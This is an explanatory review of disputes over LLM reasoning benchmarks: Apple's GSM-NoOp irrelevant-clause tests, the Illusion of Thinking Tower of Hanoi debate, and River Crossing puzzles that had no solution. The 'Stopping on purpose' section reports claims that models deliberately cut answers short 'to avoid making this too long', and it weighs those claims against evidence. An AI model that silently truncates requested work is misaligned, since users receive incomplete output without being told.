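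The Apple team ran two tests to see whether worked examples would help in the same way. In the first, the team replaced the eight GSM8K examples in its usual prompt with eight solved versions of the question the model was about to answer, each with different numbers and without the added clause. The main models' scores stayed within their normal variation, but some weaker models did much better, which the team called notable but did not explain.

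In the second test, the eight examples were other NoOp questions, with solutions that ignored the added clause. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded from the two tests that the weakness is too deep for prompting to fix, because the models still failed after being shown what to do.

The first test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reader who has seen the same problem eight times could easily decide that a new remark about small kiwis is the point of the ninth version. The second test does not have this flaw, since its examples show that such remarks are irrelevant. But the results that the paper describes for it come from small open models, which can be bad at learning from examples of this kind. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added irrelevant numbers to worked examples while keeping their solutions correct.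 On the harder of two problem sets, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B fell from 50.5% to 28.2% when all the examples had such numbers, while two larger Llama-2 models did about as well as before.

Neither Apple test included an explicit warning that a question might contain irrelevant facts. Apple's researchers also doubt that further training would help, but the extra clauses in their own training experiment mattered to the answer. Researchers who trained models on irrelevant information got better results. Anantheswaran et al. (2025), in *Cutting Through the Noise*, improved performance on such problems by about 8%. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that training with strong distractors also helped on types of problem that the training had not covered. Training therefore reduces the weakness, though an 8% gain falls far short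 of removing it.

### The maxim of relevance

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation assume the other person is trying to be helpful. He thought one rule they follow is to be relevant. If someone answers a dinner invitation with "I have an exam tomorrow", the listener assumes the answer is relevant and takes it as a refusal, even though the speaker didn't literally say no.

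A blog post from October 2024, *The grice that damned LLMs*, applies this to the kiwis. If a well-meaning friend asked the question in a pub, the writer would assume that the size of the five kiwis mattered, perhaps because a kiwi has to reach a certain size to count. The writer says people answer 190 because school has taught them that maths questions can contain traps. The writer then gave ChatGPT the problem with a warning that it came from an intelligence test and might include irrelevant information meant to mislead. ChatGPT answered 190 and identified the remark about size as irrelevant. This was a single trial with no comparison run, so it shows only that ChatGPT could solve the problem when warned about the trick.

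Mirzadeh and colleagues treat it as clear that the clauses seem relevant but don't affect the solution. They think models turn statements into operations without understanding them. For example, models commonly multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

The defence based on Grice's maxim is stronger for some of the three published examples than for others. It works best for the donation problem, because "If we plan to donate" sounds like a condition on the question, and many people would assume that the speaker wanted it taken into account. The kiwi problem is less clear. The word "but" suggests an exception, yet nothing in the question excludes small kiwis. The defence fails for the inflation problem, which is about what Liam should pay now and gives current prices. Even a reader who mistook them for last year's prices would have to raise them, but o1-preview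 lowered them, so at least some of the errors in GSM-NoOp are real mistakes.

The wording of a distractor also affects how natural the whole problem sounds. One problem in Shi and colleagues' set mentions the shoe size of someone's brother. *DIMSUM* (2025), which examines how the clauses of a text relate to one another, found that this sentence connects to nothing else in the story and makes it awkward or even incoherent. The Apple clauses read more smoothly because they connect to the quantities in the problem, but that connection also makes it easier to think they matter.

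### How people handle irrelevant facts

The Apple paper reports no human results, but other researchers have given people similar problems. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, tested 444 Dutch pupils aged roughly 8 to 12. In one problem, 684 contestants start a cycling race and 248 drop out, and some pupils also read that the contestants came from 10 countries. Average scores were lower with the irrelevant number, at 45.0% compared with 48.8% on one-step problems and 32.2% compared with 35.6% on two-step problems, but neither the overall effect nor any difference between school years was statistically significant.

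These drops are far smaller than those of the language models. But few pupils would be tempted to use the number of countries, so the problems were easier to read correctly than the one about kiwis. Hickendorff also notes that Dutch schools teach maths through realistic situations, which may give pupils unusual practice. *Word problems*, a review of the research, reports that irrelevant information does lower pupils' accuracy because they believe they should use every number in the text, so some children evidently make the same mistake as the models.

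Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel (2024), in *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?*, compared GPT-4 with 35 Ukrainian students who had competed in maths. The questions involved counting combinations, such as how many ways three girls can divide nine pearls. One version added that the girls were professional divers who could hold their breath for 8 to 10 minutes. With additions like this, the students' score fell from 78% to 64% and GPT-4's from 82% to 77%, but neither drop was significant. The paper concludes that changes in wording did not affect the students, but a 14-point fall in a sample this small is poor evidence for that conclusion.

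A longer story version of another problem asked for the number of ways to travel between cities and mentioned a choice of seven horses. GPT-4 multiplied by seven, giving 105 instead of 15, and got the problem wrong in all five attempts. All five students in the comparison got it right. Choosing a different horse arguably makes a different journey, but none of the students read the problem that way.

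*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) draws a clearer contrast between people and models. The study took puzzles in which output depends on how many people work together, and changed the work to walking. The questions still gave the number of people, but it no longer affected the answer, because a group walks no further than one person does. People found the new puzzles easier than the old ones. The models often failed them, and 52.8% of their wrong answers still used the number of people. Grice's maxim cannot excuse these errors, since people reading the same text ignored the number.

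But familiar patterns mislead people too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday problems about cause and effect so that the correct answer changed, and found that people and models failed in similar ways. Such errors alone therefore cannot show that a model is unable to reason.

### The 2026 retest

In 2026, researchers tested the ambiguity objection directly on GPT-4o, in the version current when the Apple paper came out, and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They did not have Apple's NoOp questions, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, with the three published examples as a guide. This produced 945 usable questions.

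Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then labelled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. The main analysis kept only the clauses that GPT-5.5 labelled truly irrelevant, which left 117 questions, or 12.4%. One of these clauses mentioned a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, but the customer was buying fewer. Another was that four of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls. GPT-5.5 rejected a clause stating that three of a basketball player's three-point baskets had turned out to be worth two points, which could change the total.

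On the unfiltered questions, the drop was almost the same as in the Apple paper. On the filtered ones, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero. Progress in AI cannot explain the difference for GPT-4o, because the same model was tested on both sets. The researchers concluded that it was reasonable for the models to treat the extra facts as potentially relevant.

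The retest used 117 questions and produced a score of about 95%, so the margin of error is roughly 4 points either way. That is enough to rule out a drop close to the 32 points GPT-4o originally lost on clauses of this kind, but a drop of two or three points could easily go undetected.

The filter is a bigger problem. A model inclined to use a clause is likely to label it ambiguous, so the filter may have removed the questions that models are most likely to get wrong, which would partly explain the small drop. The researchers point out that the models' errors closely tracked the labels, and read this as a sign that the models were responding to real ambiguity. But the errors would also track the labels if the auditors and the tested models had the same weakness, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the clauses, helped audit them and was one of the models tested.

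For example, the filter rejected a clause saying that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, on the grounds that both prices might be valid. But a question about what something costs today has only one sensible answer. By the same standard, the filter would probably have rejected Apple's inflation problem, the clearest of the three published mistakes.

The two auditors also often disagreed about which clauses were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 would have kept 36% of the questions, about three times as many as GPT-5.5. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If that figure covers keep-or-discard decisions, they agreed on about 73% of the questions, compared with 61% expected by chance. The drops were also indistinguishable from zero on Claude's larger set, so the result did not depend on the stricter auditor. Still, nobody reported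 asking people to judge which clauses were irrelevant.

### Distractors that leave less room for doubt

Yang and colleagues tried to avoid the ambiguity by generating each problem from a graph of its quantities and how they depend on one another, then inserting distractors at chosen points. The distractors are irrelevant by construction, so no one has to judge whether a sentence matters. They still led the tested models to choose wrong steps and make more arithmetic mistakes.

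*DAGGER* (2026), a study of maths problems in Bangla, attaches some of its extra numbers to a different person or event. A similar addition to the kiwi problem would be that Oliver's sister picked 12 kiwis of her own. This fits the story, but there is no reason to count her kiwis when the question is about Oliver's.

Irrelevant details have also troubled models newer and larger than most of those Apple tested. *BanglaMATH* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 school problems with one to four irrelevant details, and both models lost about 20% in accuracy when there were only two. These details relate to the context of the problem, as Apple's do, so some of the loss may again come from ambiguity. Yang and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that the models of 2025 still had a real weakness with irrelevant information, even if GSM-NoOp exaggerated its size.

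### The unreleased questions

Mirzadeh and colleagues offer generated datasets for download, but according to the researchers who ran the retest, Apple never released the NoOp questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues also do not say whether people or a model wrote the clauses, or whether anyone checked them for ambiguity. Outsiders can examine only a few examples, which range from a clear mistake to a debatable reading.

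The missing information could greatly change the result. If about a third of the 100 templates had clauses that a sensible reader might use, and GPT-4o always used them, that would account for its whole drop of 31.8 points. A share of one third is quite possible, since even the more lenient auditor in the retest rejected nearly two thirds of the clauses. But Apple's clauses may have had far fewer flaws than those in the retest, and the similar drops on the two sets do not prove that the questions were alike.

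Ambiguity alone also doesn't explain why Phi-3-mini lost four times as many points as o1-preview when both faced the same kinds of clause. Stronger models may be better at guessing what the writer of a maths test wants, or at working out what matters in a problem. Anyone with the original questions could learn a lot about this by testing how often people use the extra number too.

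## The Illusion of Thinking and the dispute over Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, eight months after Apple's GSM-Symbolic study, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at the company released *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. Models that did well on the small puzzles failed completely on the large ones. Four of the six authors had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, later that year.

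Critics replied within days, and much of the argument was about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They argued that solutions to the large versions are too long to write out, that models stop early on purpose, and that a model able to write a program for the puzzle has understood it. They also pointed out that some of the study's other puzzles had no solution. The Apple team answered in an appendix to a revised version from November 2025, with data showing that the models went wrong long before they reached their output limits. The two sides still disagree about whether such mistakes are failures of reasoning.

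### Four puzzles and matched pairs of models

The team used puzzles because it distrusted maths benchmarks. Like the MathArena team, it had found signs that models had seen some of the 2024 AIME questions. With a puzzle, researchers can raise the difficulty one step at a time while keeping the rules the same.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of N disks from the first of three pegs to the third | 2^N − 1 moves |
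| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Restack N blocks in a given order | roughly proportional to N |

These puzzles are well known, so the design does not rule out contamination. The team itself thinks the training data probably contains standard solutions to them.

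"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compared reasoning models with standard models built on the same base. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a long chain of reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. The team picked these models because outsiders can read their reasoning, which OpenAI does not allow for its own models. The team also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model.

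The team collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The prompt explained the rules, gave a small solved example and asked for the complete list of moves. A program then played the moves one by one. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but a solution with more moves than necessary still counted as correct.

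### Three ranges of difficulty

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. The pattern was similar when the team gave both kinds the same total number of tokens, which let the standard models make more attempts.

The paper gives no margins of error, as Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) complain in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. With 25 answers, a score of 50% has a margin of about 20 points either way, so some of the gaps on medium puzzles may be due to chance. Chance does not explain the collapse, because a model that gets 0 out of 25 is unlikely to have a true success rate much above 11%.

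Shojaee and colleagues were more struck by the number of tokens the models used for reasoning. It rose with the size of the puzzle at first, then fell as accuracy approached zero, although most answers were far from the token limit. The fall was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. The team took this decline as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far this kind of reasoning can scale.

The team also checked the partial solutions in Claude's reasoning. On small puzzles, Claude often found the answer early and then considered wrong ones. In one published example, it solved a two-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes three moves, and then repeated the solution six times. On medium puzzles it tended to find the right answer late, and on large ones it never found it.

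In another experiment, the prompt included the algorithm for solving Tower of Hanoi, so the models only had to follow it. They still failed at about the same puzzle size as they had without it. "The Illusion of Thinking" calls this surprising, because working out a method should take far more effort than carrying one out.

### The recursive solution and its length

In Tower of Hanoi, the disks start stacked in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player may move only the top disk of a stack and may never put a disk on a smaller one. To move N disks to the third peg, the player moves the top N − 1 disks to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the other N − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and N take 2^N − 1.

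The models had to write each move as three numbers in brackets. The pegs are numbered from 0, so [1, 0, 2] moves disk 1 from the first peg to the third. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment on the Apple paper, began as satire and was mostly written by Anthropic's Claude Opus. It gives a figure of about 10 tokens per move. At that rate, the lists of moves have the following lengths.

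| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

The largest puzzle whose list of moves fits within the token limit has 12 disks. The Apple study originally included larger puzzles, and no model could have written out their shortest solutions. But the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, and the accuracy of most had collapsed by 9, where the list would have used less than a tenth of the available tokens.

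Lawsen's first version seemed to explain this. It assumed that a model would write out all its moves so far at every step of its reasoning, because the prompt asked for complete lists while thinking. The token count would then grow with the square of the number of moves, to about 5 × (2^N)² for N disks, and pass 64,000 between 6 and 7 disks, almost exactly where the models began to fail. Readers pointed out that on large puzzles, models instead go straight to the final list. Lawsen withdrew the calculation and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the true limit.

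Khan and colleagues, who work for the drug company Pfizer but wrote in a personal capacity, used a lower figure of 8 tokens a move and also arrived at 13 disks. This does not match the failure points in the Apple study, although they wrote that it does. They were right that reasoning also uses part of the token limit, but by their own estimate it takes 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on moderately hard puzzles. That could leave little room for a 12-disk solution but would make no difference at 8 disks.

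In its reply, the Apple team removed the puzzles above 12 disks and reported where the first mistakes occurred. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, though another part of the same appendix puts it around move 50. With 10 disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. The output limit does not explain an illegal move made only about 400 tokens into the list.

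### Stopping on purpose

In the revised comment, Lawsen argued instead that models choose to stop. Someone who repeated the experiment had posted an answer on Twitter in which the model stopped "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen thought that such a model understands the pattern and makes a reasonable decision about length, possibly because it misjudges how much it can write. On this view, a marking program that counts the answer as a failure does not distinguish a model that won't write out the full solution from one that can't.

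The first-error figures are evidence against this as the main explanation, because a model that stopped on purpose would leave a list that was correct as far as it went, and the typical failed answer contained an illegal move. Some answers may still have stopped early. The team discarded answers that did not follow the requested format but does not report how many. One score, 18.2%, is impossible with 25 answers, each worth 4 percentage points, but is consistent with 4 correct out of 22. Any abbreviated answers counted as failures unless they were among those discarded, in which case they did not lower the scores.

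The fall in reasoning tokens fits Lawsen's account better. Khan and colleagues compare it to a person who sees that a task needs thousands of moves and sensibly gives up. For Tower of Hanoi, the reason may be simpler. A model that already knows the method gains little from thinking longer before it starts to write, so a short chain of reasoning need not mean it has reached a limit.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the length of the required output explained the failures. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro puzzles of 3 to 10 disks and asked for only a few moves at a time. Each request started from the position the last one had reached, so the model never had to write a long answer. In 10 runs at each size, the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks, much as the models in the Apple study had.

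This is good evidence that the length of the answers was not the only cause of failure, although it comes from one model and few trials. Even 10 failures in 10 trials would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in four. The stepwise format also makes the puzzle harder in one respect, because the model has to work out the next move from the middle of a solution without its earlier reasoning. The total number of moves is unchanged, so a mistake in any request still makes the run fail.

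In a second version of the experiment, two copies of Gemini took turns and could see each other's moves. They did worse, and had trouble with as few as 4 disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. They kept using large numbers of tokens on puzzles they could not solve instead of giving up, so Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that the model could not plan coherently over so many steps. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for part of the work but had no role in it.

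### Small errors over many steps

A model that rarely makes a mistake will still fail at a long enough task. If it writes each token correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it writes T tokens in a row correctly with probability p^T. Listing the moves for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens. At an accuracy of 0.9999 per token, the chance of a perfect list is 0.9999^2,550, or 77%, and at 0.999 it is 8%.

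| Disks | Chance of a perfect list at 0.9999 | At 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 77% | 8% |
| 9 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 36% | under 0.01% |

Khan and colleagues argued that the Apple team should have compared its results with such a baseline. Without one, nobody can tell whether a model collapses or makes rare mistakes at a steady rate. Lawsen gave the same formula but cautioned that it assumes models cannot notice and adapt to their own limitations.

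DeepSeek-R1's results roughly fit the formula. It scored 18.2% on 8 disks and collapsed at 9. A ninth disk doubles the length of the list, which squares the chance of success, and 18.2% squared is about 3%. At that rate, all 25 answers would be wrong about 40% of the time, so the apparent collapse between 8 and 9 disks needs no special explanation.

The position of the errors fits a constant error rate less well. If R1 made mistakes at a steady rate and got 8 disks right 18.2% of the time, the first mistake in its failed answers would come around move 93 on average. The Apple paper puts the typical first mistake around move 40 or 50. If that figure holds for R1, its failed answers went wrong too early for a constant rate. A model that averaged one mistake every 40 moves would also solve a 5-disk puzzle only 46% of the time, but Claude was nearly perfect on those. The error rate must therefore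 rise with the size of the puzzle, and not smoothly, because Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

Instead of using these figures against the compounding argument, Shojaee and colleagues reran R1 at temperature zero to remove chance from its answers. It still collapsed, at 8 disks instead of 9, and they concluded that random sampling was not the main cause. This answers a narrower objection, because a model with no randomness still makes mistakes wherever its most likely token is wrong. There is also only one Tower of Hanoi puzzle of each size, so at temperature zero R1 should give nearly the same answer every time. The result for 8 disks is in effect a single attempt, which a model that succeeds 18% of the time will usually fail.

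Their better reply is that models also failed at two shorter puzzles, Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour (24 moves) and River Crossing with three pairs (11 moves). If a model gets 31 moves of Tower of Hanoi right, rare slips cannot explain its failure on an 11-move puzzle. But the shorter puzzles require searching for the right sequence of moves, so these failures are evidence of trouble with search, which Tower of Hanoi hardly tests.

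### Error rates that grow with length

Later research supports a version of the compounding argument in which errors are not independent. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) asked three reasoning models for the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle. They relabelled the disks at random to make a memorised solution useless, and supplied a rule that gives each move directly. Under this rule, the position of the last 1 in the binary form of n determines which disk to move at move n. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

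They explain this by small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant parts of the text so far. These errors build up over a long text until they push the model to a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

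If r is 1/40,000, the model gets 98% of 100-move tasks right, 63% of 200-move tasks and 22% of 400-move tasks. If errors were independent, a model that scored 98% at 100 moves would still score about 93% at 400. Accumulated noise therefore produces a plateau followed by a steep fall, which is roughly what the Apple team saw and called a collapse of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli found that their formula fitted most of their eight tasks well, while the formula for independent errors fitted poorly.

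A good fit does not prove the mechanism, since many processes could produce a curve of this shape. The formula also failed completely for one model on ordinary addition. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models tested. Still, the experiment shows that a steep fall can occur when the model has a simple rule for every move and does not need to work out a solution.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns (2025)* also gave models the plan for a long task and found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on. One cause was that models became more likely to make mistakes when their earlier text contained errors. Earlier errors can't explain the first wrong move in a list, which is the only one that counts in the Apple study. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect and let models carry out much longer tasks in one go, though it did not remove the limit.

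If long stretches of text cause the difficulty, shorter ones should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they can. They solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using fairly small models without reasoning training. Each request gave a model only the information it needed for a single move. The system asked for the same move several times until one answer led every other by a set number of votes, and it discarded answers with signs of trouble, such as bad formatting.

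With one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k), where p is the chance that a single vote is right. A model that is right 99% of the time would normally fail after about 100 moves. With k = 4, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about one in 100 million per move, and the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle to about 1%. This assumes the votes are independent, so the team removed answers likely to share the same error.

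Dellibarda Varela's team also split up the puzzle, without success, but did not use voting to catch mistakes. The million-step result shows that language models can supply every move of a very long solution, but not that one model can do so alone, because Meyerson and colleagues designed the division into steps and the error correction. They work mainly at Cognizant, which has an interest in such systems.

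### Length as a measure of difficulty

The Apple paper measures difficulty by the number of moves in the shortest solution. Lawsen objected that this confuses hard problems with long ones. In Tower of Hanoi, a player who knows the method has one obvious move at each step, however many disks there are. Blocks World has shorter solutions but many possible moves at each step, and finding the shortest solution is a hard computational problem. Lawsen also quoted a prompt that asked for the minimum sequence of moves, although the marking program accepted any valid sequence. A model that followed the prompt would have attempted a harder task than the one the team scored. The November version of the paper drops the word "minimum" from the prompt.

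The two sides disagree less on this point than it seems. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the number of moves did not predict which puzzles models would fail, and suggested that models do better on puzzles they have seen more often in training. They now say they use size mainly to compare results within one puzzle. But a larger Tower of Hanoi puzzle requires more repetitions of the same easy decision, so the test measures how long a model can keep making that decision correctly more than how well it can solve a hard problem.

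Critics suggested that supplying the algorithm made no difference because the models already knew it. The Apple team replied by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, and again found no improvement. But the Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move, while the one for Checker Jumping requires the model to try each possible move in turn and go back when it reaches a dead end. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution and keep track of every failed branch, so it is unsurprising that the instructions did not help. The Checker Jumping experiment therefore can't show that models fail even when they only need to carry out prescribed steps.

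### Programs instead of lists

Lawsen also asked models to solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks by writing a function in the programming language Lua that prints the moves. Listing every move would take about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit, but the programs took fewer than 5,000. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, but gives no figures and says the budget allowed too few trials for proper statistics.

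The result is believable but shows less than it might seem to, because the program that solves the puzzle for 3 disks also solves it for 15. The program is also a common textbook exercise, which a model could reproduce from memory. The test does show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models whose accuracy collapsed in the Apple study, could state a correct general method, so its failure with 8 disks was not due to ignorance of the solution.

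Khan and colleagues argued more broadly that by banning code, the Apple team forced models to write out thousands of steps themselves, work that a good problem solver would leave to a computer. Their own evidence is a few chat sessions on River Crossing. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With a Python interpreter, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, after its own simulation showed that its first plan would fail. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the same interpreter but ran a faulty plan without noticing, so tools alone were not enough. Khan and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without tools.

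Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to study how models reason, and that they could learn nothing about this from a program's correct answer. They compared the critics to a student who objects to doing integration by hand in an exam because software can do it. They also argued that one can use a tool correctly without understanding the problem, citing the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

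The exam comparison is fair, since teachers have good reasons to ban calculators and researchers may want to know what a model can do unaided. The Chinese room is a poor example, however, because the person in the room follows written rules step by step, which is what the supplied-algorithm experiment asked the models to do. If following rules without error does not show understanding, neither would a perfect list of 255 moves.

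The team also asked how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be trusted to write complex code. But people write programs for calculations they could never finish by hand. Gary Marcus, who welcomed the study, concedes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, that many people also fail with 8 disks, and replies that this is why computers were invented. His reply is a reason to expect a machine to be reliable, but it also supports the critics, because a model that writes a program is using a computer for just this kind of task. The Apple study reports no human results, so nobody knows how far people would get under its conditions, with one attempt and no physical disks.

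### Newer models on the same puzzle

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, ran a similar study with nine puzzles and six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the Apple study had also tested. On Tower of Hanoi, all six solved the two easiest levels, and the weaker ones began to fail at the third. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth. Some newer models therefore got further than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but GPT-5 Pro failed at the fourth level even though it had the best results across all nine puzzles, with about 80% of its answers correct. The paper reports results by level rather than by number of disks, so they do not show how far the threshold has moved since the Apple study.

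The scoring also revives the dispute over output limits. Utsho and colleagues recorded a "fail" when a model gave a readable answer that broke the rules, and a "collapse" when it gave no complete, readable answer within its token budget. They set that budget high enough for the easier levels and did not raise it for the harder ones. The models that dropped out at the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi all collapsed. GPT-5 Pro may have lost track of the disks, run out of tokens or skipped writing out the list. The Apple team could use the position of the first wrong move to rule out a lack of space, but that check cannot be applied to a missing answer.

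*The Illusion of Thinking* also argues that a model with a genuine algorithm should get worse gradually, and that a sudden drop points to pattern-matching. Tower of Hanoi cannot support this argument because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Even with a constant accuracy of 0.999 per token, the success rate falls from 73% at 5 disks to 8% at 8, a drop that can be predicted from a formula in the same paper.

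### Carrying out a procedure and reasoning

The objection about output limits was correct for puzzles with 13 or more disks, and the Apple team removed those cases. For smaller puzzles, the position of the errors refutes the objection, and the stepwise experiment also counts against it. More data could settle how often models stop on purpose, or whether errors accumulate as Raju and Netrapalli propose. But even if they are right, people could still disagree about whether a model that knows the method and loses its place has failed to reason.

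Researchers answer this differently because they define reasoning differently. Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out logical steps as part of reasoning, along with understanding a problem and exploring possible solutions. Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as producing a sequence of valid steps to a goal, so any illegal move is a failure of reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* treats execution and reasoning as separate abilities and attributes failures on long, simple tasks to execution. Meyerson and colleagues leave the question to philosophers.

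The Apple researchers' position is hard to reconcile with the one they took on GSM-Symbolic. In that dispute, both sides agreed that an arithmetic slip was not a failure of reasoning. A model that knows the recursive method but moves the wrong disk at move 40 seems to have made the same kind of mistake. By that standard, Tower of Hanoi mostly tests accurate execution rather than reasoning.

The best argument for the Apple view is that reasoning requires keeping track of a changing situation as well as being able to state a method. Like the puzzle, a long proof or plan consists of steps that are easy one at a time, and someone who loses track after 40 of them cannot be relied on to finish it. On this view, the collapse is a real limitation even if every individual error is trivial.

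*LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and requires them to write down the position of the pieces after every move. This shows whether a model picked the wrong move or picked the right move and then recorded the result incorrectly. The Apple team's simulator identified the first illegal move in each list, but a list of moves alone cannot show which of these mistakes led to it.

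## River Crossing puzzles that had no solution

River Crossing, another of the four puzzles in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, has far shorter solutions than Tower of Hanoi, yet the models did worse on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but no more than five in River Crossing. Critics then noticed that the larger versions of the puzzle had no solution, and the Apple team dropped them. People have since argued about how much of the paper the mistake invalidates.

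### Actors, agents and a small boat

In the puzzle, N actors and their N agents want to cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too, because the agents are afraid of losing clients to one another. This rule applies on both banks and in the boat, and the boat can't travel empty.

*River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) traces the puzzle to a collection by Alcuin from about 800 AD, in which the travellers are three men, each with a sister. Later versions made them jealous husbands and their wives. Three pairs can cross in 11 moves using a boat that holds two. The table shows the first seven moves of Efimova's solution, where a1, a2 and a3 are the actors and A1, A2 and A3 are their agents.

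| Move | In the boat | Near bank afterwards | Far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1, a2 cross | a3, A1, A2, A3 | a1, a2 |
| 2 | a2 returns | a2, a3, A1, A2, A3 | a1 |
| 3 | a2, a3 cross | A1, A2, A3 | a1, a2, a3 |
| 4 | a1 returns | a1, A1, A2, A3 | a2, a3 |
| 5 | A2, A3 cross | a1, A1 | a2, a3, A2, A3 |
| 6 | a3, A3 return | a1, a3, A1, A3 | a2, A2 |
| 7 | A1, A3 cross | a1, a3 | a2, A1, A2, A3 |

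Move 6 is the difficult one because two people go back, leaving two on the far bank where there had been four. A solver who always tries to get more people across will miss it. After move 7 all the agents are on the far bank, so no actor is at risk on either side, and the last four moves just ferry the actors over.

### Why six pairs cannot cross in a boat for three

Efimova's proof starts from the fact that when there are agents on both banks, every agent must be with their own actor, since an actor separated from their agent would be left with a rival agent. So to get all the agents across, the group must pass through positions with complete pairs on each bank. From such a position, the boat can take either complete pairs or all the agents on its bank, with or without some of their actors.

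With a boat for three, the group can get three pairs to the far side by sending three actors over first and their agents afterwards. Someone then has to bring the boat back, and because one person alone would break up a pair, a complete pair returns, leaving two pairs on the far bank. If the group started with five pairs, three are now on the near bank, and their three agents exactly fill the boat. If it started with six, four agents are waiting and the boat holds only three. The group can then only send a pair over and bring a pair back, or undo its earlier moves.

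Efimova lists every position the group can reach. Six pairs can reach 17 positions, counting only how many actors and agents are on each bank and where the boat is, and none of these positions has everyone across the river.

Any number of pairs can cross in a boat that holds four. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, so each round trip leaves one more pair on the far bank, and no actor ever leaves their agent. N pairs need 2N − 3 moves this way, so six pairs cross in nine moves, fewer than three pairs need in a boat that holds two.

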